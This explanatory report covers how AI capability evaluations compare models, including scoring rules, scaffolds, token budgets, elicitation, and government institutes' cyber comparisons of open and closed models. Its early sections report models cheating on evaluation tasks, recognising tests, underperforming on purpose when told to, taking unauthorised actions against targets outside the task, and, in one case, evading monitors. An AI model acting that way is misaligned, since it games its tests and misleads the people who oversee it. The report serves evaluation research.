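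Sol's rank also depends on the scoring rule. A score of 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A score of more than 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

The estimates differ so widely partly because a time horizon is very sensitive to how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 50% at 8 hours if it falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, but at 64 hours if it falls by 5. The slope depends heavily on the longest tasks, and excluding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

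### Why one scoring rule affects models differently

How METR counted cheating made much less difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than for Sol. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and METR's staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 45 minutes when METR counted cheating as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes, about 40% longer, when it counted cheating as success. For Sol, the larger estimate was at least 23 times the smaller one.

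How cheating is scored can change a ranking. In an invented example, models A and B each attempt 100 tasks. A solves 50 honestly, cheats on 2 and fails 48. B solves 45 honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Model A | Model B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 50% | 45% | A by 5 |
| Leave out | 51% | 60% | B by 9 |
| Count as success | 52% | 70% | B by 18 |

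The evaluator doesn't know how many of the 25 tasks model B could have solved honestly. Its true score is 45% if it could have solved none of them and 70% if it could have solved them all. Model A's true score must lie between 50% and 52%. The same rule leaves far more uncertainty about B's score, and running the same tests again would not reduce that uncertainty if B kept cheating.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when a test measures whether a model can do the work as specified. The case is less clear in a cyber test, where a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill but hasn't shown that it can break into the intended target. An evaluator can record the break-in as separate evidence without giving credit for the original task.

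Instructions affect how often models cheat, so giving every model the same prompt can also make a comparison unfair. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can influence the cheating rate. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that AISI found wording had a large effect on a related behaviour, taking malicious actions against targets outside the task. In simulated cyber tests, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

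How often a model cheats also depends on the test. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target, and reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for Astra. AISI's 60 runs show that Astra's rate is not 0% on every cyber task. Evaluators therefore have to count cheating in a comparison's own runs to know how much it affects that comparison.

### Awareness of being tested and deliberate underperformance

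A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises that it is being tested. Deliberate underperformance, also called sandbagging, means that a model intentionally does worse on a test than it could. A model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can, so evidence of awareness is not evidence of underperformance.

Apollo measured how often models expressed awareness in their reasoning. At the "xhigh" effort setting, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At "max", Astra's rate was 50.6%. Separately, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue more than 54,000 real tasks from its own staff in a simulated environment. Astra expressed awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%.

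Astra showed more awareness than the older model in both tests, but the rates depend strongly on the test and the effort setting. The rates also include only awareness that a model puts in writing. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, which could make its awareness harder to spot. Outsiders can't make the comparison if a company hides its model's reasoning.

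There is less evidence that current models underperform on capability tests without being told to. METR examined 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's reasoning. An automated monitor flagged seven for possible underperformance, but all seven were false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could have missed some real cases. METR thought the model could probably tell when it was being tested, and acknowledged having no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance.

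METR also checked whether the model's results fitted its scores on other benchmarks and the trend from earlier models. This check would flag a model that did badly only on METR's tasks, but it might miss one that held back by a similar amount on every test, or by a small amount on some.

Models can underperform when told to. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the accuracy of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed them to do worse. But on an internal software-engineering test, Sol did not underperform even when instructed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform without OpenAI's monitors detecting it when the company pushes it to evade them. These experiments do not measure how often the models would underperform unprompted, but a 16-point drop in one model's score would be enough to reverse many of the rankings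 in published comparisons.

### What further training can and cannot rule out

Fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on the tested task, is one way to look for ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. Charnock and colleagues say it gives a more reliable upper bound on capability, and they include it in their second access level.

Suppose an evaluator trains a model on a few hundred correct solutions and then tests it on new tasks of the same kind. Its score rises from 40% to 75%, while an older model that also started at 40% reaches only 48% with the same training. The newer model probably had much of this ability already, because a few hundred examples are probably too few to teach all of it. Fine-tuning can also teach new skills, so the evaluator needs the comparison with the older model to separate new skills from hidden ones.

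Even a clear rise doesn't show why the model scored low at first. It may have held back deliberately, refused some tasks or misunderstood the required format. The reason hardly matters for a threshold test, because the first score was too low in each case. But to make a claim about the model's intentions, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning.

If fine-tuning doesn't raise a model's score, simple explanations for the low score, such as an unfamiliar format or a habit of refusing, become less likely. But this doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, because the training may have used too few examples, or poor ones. Good examples are hard to produce for long cyber tasks, since a human expert might need many hours for each one. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions, but it can only strengthen successful behaviour that the model shows at least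 occasionally, so it can't help a model that never makes a real attempt.

Fine-tuning can also make a comparison less equal if one developer allows it and another doesn't, because the evaluator then has a fine-tuned score for only one model. Comparing the models' prompted scores avoids this problem. The evaluator can still use the fine-tuned score to judge whether the fine-tuned model has reached a threshold.

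## How government institutes match resources across models

Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers, which makes it hard to match resources between the two. Governments still compare them to estimate how soon a capability now restricted by one company's safeguards will be available without those safeguards.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

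AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates this delay for cyber attacks. AISI tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, it found earlier closed models with comparable scores and counted the months between the release dates.

One test had 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 need at least ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

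The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

| Test | Held equal | Not held equal | What the match supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Tasks, five attempts per task, 2.5M tokens per attempt | Hosting, cost, extra attempts after V4-Pro refused | The open models trail by 4 to 5 months on short cyber tasks |
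| The Last Ones | Network, ten runs, 100M tokens per run | Hosting, cost | GLM-5.2 trails by almost 7 months on a long attack, and V4-Pro by more |

AISI summarises the results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This understates V4-Pro's lag on the network attack. V4-Pro does worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4-Pro must be more than seven months behind the frontier. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

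Runs with the same number of tokens differed widely in cost. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed sum of money could therefore make many more attempts with V4-Pro, which a comparison at equal tokens does not capture.

AISI warns readers not to extend its estimate to other capabilities, and an American evaluation supports this warning. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also finds the model's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, but finds its overall capability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

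### Whether the set-up widened the gap

AISI did not adapt its set-up to the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It doesn't name the scaffold it used. Closed models have led AISI's cyber tests since the tests began in 2023, so if AISI has improved a scaffold since then, it probably did so mostly on closed models.

The clearest evidence that this kind of mismatch can matter comes from mathematics. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which specifies the answer format. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about the same as the best American models. Without the prompt, its scores were 5% to 10% lower, so an evaluator who used a generic prompt would have reported a gap that a few lines of text could remove. A fixed answer format probably matters less in a cyber task, where the model can see whether its commands work.

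Security companies have found smaller gaps than the institutes did, or none. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in tests by Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 experiment in which the Israeli firm A Security ran seven newer models inside its own four-agent system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities per run. GLM 5.3 and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86%.

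These results are weak evidence about scaffolds because the tasks changed as well. A Security gave its agents 100 leads to follow, so the models had less to plan than in a network attack. Each of its test systems contained 14 vulnerabilities, so DeepSeek's lead over Gemini was about one vulnerability per run. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic.

Two findings suggest that a better scaffold would not have changed AISI's estimate much. First, when AISI repeated the short-task comparison with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks in its suite, each open model still matched the same closed models. Second, the closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were much more capable than earlier ones, and GLM-5.2's gap would fall from four months to about two only if it caught up with them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a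 model can turn known browser vulnerabilities into working attacks, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 would have to almost double its score to match GPT-5.5, so elicitation could easily add a few points without changing the gap in months.

### The American centre and its unit of compute

The American evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a centre within NIST. By October 2026, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its published evaluations all carry the old name.

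CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and used the same basic method for GLM-5.2 two months later. It ran most agent tests in a standard ReAct scaffold and limited each attempt by weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each token of the history once, while total input counts a token again every time the model rereads it. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens for capture-the-flag tasks and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. ExploitBench had a limit of 300 messages instead.

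The formula addresses the problem that a token limit charges as much for rereading as for writing. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model wrote 500. A second model works in the same way but also writes 8,000 reasoning tokens per turn, which the scaffold then discards. If AISI's limit of 2.5 million counts every token equally, as its 100 million limit does, the two models get these numbers of turns:

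| Invented model | Turns within 2.5M total tokens | Turns within 1M weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons little | about 50 | about 200 |
| Reasons at length | about 45 | about 92 |

The American limit allows both models to do more work than AISI's, although it looks smaller. But it cuts the second model's turns by more than half, while AISI's limit affects the two models almost equally. Two institutes could therefore favour different models even if each gives every model "the same budget".

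The choice of weights fits some models better than others. The weights are close to the price ratios of GPT-5.4 mini, for which new input costs 17% as much as output and cached input costs 1.7% as much. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ratios are 50% and 0.4%.

CAISI took more care over hosting than over prompts. It downloaded the open models' weights and ran them on rented servers, which also kept its private tasks away from the Chinese developers. For GLM-5.2, it chose the compressed version of the weights that Z.ai seems to serve to its own customers. It used the developers' recommended settings, with reasoning set to maximum and earlier reasoning retained. To check its installation, it reproduced the developers' scores on public question sets. That check would catch damaged weights, but it might miss a fault in how the server handles tool calls, because those questions need no tools.

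In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched off. All the models kept their trained refusals, although anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals.

### Four estimates for one DeepSeek model

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

| Evaluator | Tests | V4 Pro's closest match | Gap |
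|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. Both tests used the ReAct scaffold, so a general mismatch between V4 Pro and ReAct would not explain why the PortBench gap is larger. V4 Pro may have benefited from seeing public problems in training, or it may be worse at the kind of work PortBench requires.

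To combine its benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, so that

chance that model i solves task j = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ converts the difference into a probability. On CAISI's scale, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

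This method can combine many tests, but it gives each model only one ability estimate. If V4 Pro scores lower because the scaffold or token limit suits it badly, its ability estimate falls too. The method also filled a gap in the data by estimating V4 Pro's 32% score on the capture-the-flag tasks from a subset of them.

Cost comparisons depend heavily on which American model the evaluator picks. In 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model. For V4 Pro, CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability and token prices, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had a similar score on short cyber tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Both institutes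 counted only tasks that the two models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

### Kimi K3 and the end of publication

The American centre's latest known evaluation is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, first released on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten runs, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench.

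That assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report from the same month gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither document explains the difference. The difference is too small to affect the ranking, but it shows that two official publications can report different scores for the same model on the same public benchmark.

| American evaluation | Held equal | Not held equal | What the match supports |
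|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ReAct, weighted-token limits, benchmarks chosen in advance | Hosting, one partly estimated score | About 8 months behind on this set of tests |
| GLM-5.2 | ReAct, weighted-token or message limits | Hosting, external filters, Z.ai's mathematics prompt | Level with Opus 4.6 on cyber and GPT-5.2 overall |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench tasks, 100M tokens per run on The Last Ones | Fewer tests than for other models | Ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models on two cyber tests |

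Published criticism of the centre has focused on its independence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could lead to findings being altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions. NIST also gives the centre the job of assessing "adversary" systems and promoting American interests abroad, so the centre has a stake in how Chinese models compare. Choosing benchmarks in advance gives some protection against bias, but outsiders can't check scores on private tasks.

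CAISI may not publish many more scores of any kind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still came out in July, but by November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### The joint testing exercises

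An international network of government institutes has published reports on three joint exercises. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which tested models in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents. In it, Seah and colleagues removed tools and varied temperature on two cyber benchmarks. This third exercise was meant to study testing methods, so its report identifies the models only by letters.

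One half of the exercise measured whether agents behaved safely when a task involved fraud or a leak of sensitive information. Singapore ran a large closed model, A, and a smaller open one, B, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with one run per task. Model A behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and model B in about 23%.

The grading makes this gap hard to interpret. On some harmless tasks, the rules counted an agent as unsafe if it failed because it couldn't use the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in some kind of execution failure. Model B may therefore have scored lower partly because it was less competent.

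Replacing human graders with a model would have changed the results too. One judge model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Translation errors sometimes broke the tools, so part of the variation between languages doesn't reflect how safely the models behave.

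In the cyber half, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on Cybench and the easier Intercode. The three agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7 and access to a command line and Python. Each institute then changed different settings.

Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Model F reached it in only 19%, because it usually used a tool that let it give up. A larger budget barely improved E's results, so the limit was not what kept E from doing better.

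The number of attempts mattered more. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and model E did the same with 39. Two institutes that each made a single attempt at each task could therefore easily disagree about which tasks a model can do. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Additional instructions to reason had no significant effect.

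Higher temperatures lowered model E's cyber scores, but South Korea found no significant difference when it varied model A's temperature on the fraud and leakage tasks. An institute therefore can't assume a setting is harmless just because it was in another test.

| Part of the exercise | Held equal | Not held equal | What the match supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and leakage | Original tasks, simple scaffold, one run per task | Translation quality, human graders | A passed more often than B, for reasons that may include competence |
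| Cyber | Benchmarks and baseline settings | Settings that each institute chose to vary | Which settings affected these two models |

The exercise is weaker evidence on whether institutes can reproduce one another's results. The statistical model that Seah and colleagues chose for the cyber data includes terms for tokens, tools, prompt and temperature, but not for the institute that ran the test. A difference in hosting or installation between institutes could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the setting that one of them changed.

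Six of the nine participants ran models, but they didn't always repeat the same test. On the fraud and leakage tasks, France used a different model from Singapore's, and South Korea varied the temperature and model size. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks and tools and helped analyse the cyber results, but no record shows it running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own. The United States did not take part in the exercise on agents, though the institutes used its version of Cybench.

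The evaluations of GLM-5.2 are better evidence that the institutes agree. AISI and CAISI used different short cyber tasks, budget units and hosts, and both found the model comparable to Opus 4.6. But neither built a scaffold around the model, so both could have underestimated it in the same way.

### What keeps institutes from matching more

Tokens are a small part of the cost. At AISI's prices, ten full runs of The Last Ones cost about $850 with Opus 4.6 and $12 with V4-Pro. Even the American centre could afford that on its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's according to the Associated Press. Repeating old tests costs more, because an institute that raises its token limit has to rerun every earlier model to keep tracking the trend. AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks in its main comparison so that it could include historical results.

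Confidential tasks keep answers out of training data, but they make it harder for institutes to check each other's results, because sharing the questions for replication increases the risk of a leak. The joint cyber tests used two public benchmarks. A company official who worked with the American centre on a chemistry test told FedScoop that governments need questions no model has seen, because models become fitted to widely distributed tests.

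Access to closed models depends on agreements with their developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards. An institute without such an agreement would have to test the public version and might record refusals as failures. The cyber half of the joint exercise avoided this problem by using open models, but this excluded the most capable closed models.

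AISI and CAISI had little time to assess Kimi K3. They first published their assessment a week after the model's release, before Moonshot made the weights public. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability uses the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the estimates for other models use several benchmarks.

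## Designs for a fair comparison and the rules on reporting

Two evaluators can agree about a model, as AISI and CAISI did about GLM-5.2, and still share a flaw in their designs. There are four main designs for a comparison. The costs below assume that two models each attempt 100 tasks five times, for 1,000 runs in all.

| Design | Procedure | Cost beyond 1,000 ordinary runs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
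| One fixed protocol | Give both models the same scaffold, tools and budget | None | The protocol suits one model better |
| Best effort | Find a good protocol for each model, then test it on new tasks | Staff time and trial runs | The evaluator works harder on one model |
| Capability curves | Give both models one large budget and record when each run succeeds | Longer runs | The scaffold still suits one model better |
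| An actor's budget | Describe an attacker and spend what that attacker could afford | Depends on the attacker | The description is wrong or soon out of date |

A fixed protocol is the easiest design to repeat, and a short pilot can catch the worst mismatches between model and scaffold. Zhu and colleagues describe a mismatch that arises when a model has no built-in format for tool calls and writes them as ordinary text, which the scaffold must interpret. A strict scaffold treats a call with a stray comma as failed, while a lenient one repairs it. An evaluator who reads twenty transcripts from each model would probably notice this problem, but would probably miss a scaffold that lowers one model's score by 5 points.

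Measuring capability curves requires longer runs, but not more runs. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations "over a large shared compute range at matched budgets". AISI's cyber runs cost $10 on average with a cap of 50 million tokens, so 1,000 runs would cost about $10,000. McFadyen and colleagues regard the scores from their simple scaffold as a lower bound on what the models can do, and this bound may be closer to actual capability for one model than for another.

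### What an attacker could afford

To set a budget by actor, the evaluator first describes the attacker's money, time, hardware and skill. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, describes one such attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code uses this profile in its rules on protecting models from theft, but an evaluator could use it to set a budget for a cyber test.

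Tokens are cheap for such a group. If a run of 100 million tokens costs $720, the higher of the two Opus 5.5 estimates above, $1 million pays for almost 1,400 runs. Staff time matters more. Ten people working for three months provide about 130 person-weeks, while METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for its time-horizon study. An evaluator who matches the group's token budget but not its staff time will probably underestimate what the group could achieve.

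In 2025, researchers at Princeton University set a budget of this kind in hardware, giving an attacker eight hours on one high-end GPU to improve a cyber agent built on an open model. The attacker could use the GPU time for repeated attempts, longer runs, better prompts, further training or changes to the agent's workflow. The agent's success rate on Intercode rose by more than 40% in relative terms, which would raise a 50% success rate to over 70%.

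In this design, the evaluator gives both models the same money and staff time, and divides these between tuning and attempts as the attacker would. A cheaper model gets more attempts, which is right for this purpose because a real attacker would get them too. A GPU allowance works only for open models, so a comparison with a closed model has to set the budget in money.

### Equal elicitation effort

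A best-effort comparison is fair only if the evaluator tries equally hard with both models. Staff hours are the simplest measure of effort, but a team that has worked with Claude for two years will achieve more in 40 hours with a new Claude model than with a new DeepSeek model.

Counting the protocols tried avoids this problem, but ten small changes to a prompt cover a much narrower range than ten different scaffolds. The evaluator can use the same list of scaffolds for both models and allow each the same number of additional, model-specific changes.

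A stopping rule gives more tuning to the models that are still improving from it. For example, the evaluator could keep tuning each model until three successive changes have each added less than 2 points. The evaluation needs enough tasks to detect a 2-point gain, or when tuning stops will depend on chance. A reasonable design combines a minimum number of tuning hours for each model, a shared list of scaffolds and the same stopping rule.

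The evaluator should also choose protocols on one set of tasks and measure the final scores on another. Otherwise, trying more protocols raises the score even if none is better. Suppose all the protocols are equally good for a model and their scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of three scores will exceed the true score by 3.4 points on average, and the highest of twenty by 7.5. A model tested with twenty protocols would therefore appear about 4 points stronger than an equally capable model tested with three. If the evaluator picks the best protocol on development tasks and runs only that one on the test tasks, this selection doesn't inflate the test score.

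The apparent gain from choosing the best scaffold for each model can shrink sharply on new tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office-type tasks. For nine of the models, average scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. But when the researchers chose a scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest, the average score was within 0.14 points of the score with one shared scaffold. The rate of full task completion improved more, by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

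These scaffolds were ready-made, so the result gives little evidence of what weeks of tuning for one model could add. Dangerous-capability tests also have fewer tasks to split between development and testing. If AISI set aside a third of its 96 short cyber tasks for development, the standard error on the remaining 64 would be about 22% larger than on the full set. AISI has too few simulated networks to split this way, so it would have to tune a scaffold on one network and test it on another.

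AISI has published a summary of its protocol for elicitation experiments. Researchers establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They guard against leaks between development and test data, and against differences between the two that would make the results misleading. They look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report negative results, which readers need to know how many trials were run to get the best score. AISI treats the more creative parts of elicitation, which are also the hardest to equalise between models, as evolving norms.

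### Measuring the difference

Both models should attempt the same tasks, and the evaluator should compare them task by task. Suppose A solves 60 of 100 tasks and B solves 50. Both solve 45, only A solves 15, only B solves 5, and neither solves the other 35. If the evaluator treats the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the 10-point lead has a standard error of 7 points, and chance could easily explain it. The paired calculation uses the difference on each task:

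standard error = √((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 100) = 4.4 points

The lead is now 2.3 standard errors from zero.

Repeated runs reduce only the second term in the variance of the lead:

variance of the lead = V(tasks) / J + V(runs) / (J × R)

Here J is the number of tasks and R the number of runs per task. V(tasks) is the variance of the true lead across tasks, and V(runs) is the variance of the measured lead between runs of the same task. Suppose their standard deviations are 30 and 60 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 6.7 points for one run per task, 4.0 for five and 3.3 for twenty. Adding runs without adding tasks cannot bring it below 3.0.

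To find out whether the lead depends on the scaffold, the evaluator runs every model in every scaffold on every task. This is a crossed design, and a standard way to analyse it is

log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + αₘ + βₛ + γₘₛ + τⱼ

P is the chance that model m solves task j in scaffold s. The term μ sets the overall level, α is the model's general strength, β is how much the scaffold helps every model, and τ is how easy the task is. The interaction, γ, is how much better or worse this model does in this scaffold than the other terms predict. CAISI's ability scale has no such term. A's lead in scaffold s is

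(α for A − α for B) + (γ for A in s − γ for B in s)

The scaffold and task terms cancel. The evaluator can include budgets by letting s stand for a whole protocol, such as "scaffold 1 with 50 million tokens".

Five runs at one task contain less information than single runs at five tasks, because the same task may suit model A every time. The evaluator should add a term for how well each task suits each model, or calculate the intervals by resampling whole tasks. The interaction between model and scaffold also depends on the scale. In log-odds, a rise from 50% to 60% is about as large as one from 90% to 93%, so an interaction measured in percentage points may disappear in log-odds. The same model leads in a given scaffold on both scales.

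Yao and colleagues calculate the interaction in points, as a score minus the model's average, minus the scaffold's average, plus the overall average. Kimi K3 scored 60.0 in Claude Code. Its average across scaffolds was 66.0, Claude Code's average across models was 65.9 and the overall average was 65.0, so Kimi K3 scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code than expected from these averages. A comparison that used only Claude Code would have put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage. But Yao and colleagues ran each task only once in each combination of model and scaffold, so the smaller interactions may be noise.

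### A cautious rule for saying which model is stronger

An evaluator should call model A stronger than model B only if A leads under every plausible protocol and the 95% interval for each lead lies above zero. The evaluator should choose these protocols before seeing the results. They should include those a competent user would consider, except any with a known fault, such as a scaffold that deletes a password the model needs.

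If model A passes the test against model B under every protocol, A also wins the best-effort comparison over the same protocols. A scored higher than B under the protocol where B did best, so A's highest score must also be above B's. Testing more protocols does not increase the chance of wrongly calling A stronger, because A has to pass every test.

In this invented example, each interval extends 7 points either side of the lead:

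| Protocol | Model A | Model B | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 1, 2M tokens | 42% | 30% | +12 | +5 to +19 |
| Scaffold 1, 50M tokens | 58% | 49% | +9 | +2 to +16 |
| Scaffold 2, 2M tokens | 41% | 33% | +8 | +1 to +15 |
| Scaffold 2, 50M tokens | 55% | 61% | −6 | −13 to +1 |

A leads by almost 6 points on average, but under the rule an evaluator can't call it the stronger model overall, because B is ahead in scaffold 2 with the large budget. B may not really be better there, since the interval includes zero. The evaluator can report that A is stronger in scaffold 1 at both budgets and in scaffold 2 at the small one, and that the fourth comparison is unresolved. More tasks might settle it. If A's score minus B's stayed at −6 points and the interval narrowed to between −9.5 and −2.5, the evaluator would conclude that the ranking depends on the protocol.

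For a threshold test, the evaluator should look at each model's highest score. If the danger threshold is 55%, both models reach it, so A's lead in three of the four rows is no reason to treat B as safer.

The rule is often inconclusive. Suppose A truly leads by 8 points under all four protocols, and each lead has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the four errors were independent, an evaluator applying the rule would confirm that A is stronger only about 16% of the time. With a standard error of 2 points, which requires about three times as many tasks, that rises to 92%. In practice, the errors are correlated because the protocols use the same tasks, so the real chances are somewhat better. An evaluator should still calculate them before deciding how many tasks to run.

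Yao and colleagues' general-task results illustrate the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemma 4 31B by more than 10 points in all seven scaffolds, which is probably far more than chance would produce on 274 tasks. Sol also beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in all seven, but by only 0.3 points in Codex, so this ranking would fail the rule. Sol led GLM-5.3-Flash in six scaffolds and trailed it by 0.7 points in Nanobot.

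Zhu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which one model is strictly better than another only if it dominates on correctness, number of steps, token cost and speed together. This makes sense for someone choosing a model to use, but it is a poor test of danger, because a model that breaks into more networks is more dangerous even if it takes longer.

### Mandatory disclosure or a standard set-up

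Crossed designs are still rare, so readers mostly have to compare scores from single protocols. Two position papers from 2026 suggest ways to make such comparisons more reliable.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that scores on long tasks are valid for comparing models only if the evaluator discloses the scaffold. Under its proposal, evaluators would also either use one scaffold for every model or test at least two models on each of at least two scaffolds. Each result would come with a "Harness Card" describing the machine and its limits, the tools, memory handling, the main loop, the logs, the checks on the model's output and the permissions.

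The researchers support their case with an experiment on 100 software-repair tasks, each run twice:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by at most 5. The researchers calculate that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models. The ratio is this high largely because they chose three models with similar scores and three scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate.

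They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 runs, and no lead in the table is larger than 5 points. The experiment is good evidence that scaffolds affect scores, but weak evidence that they change the ranking of these particular models.

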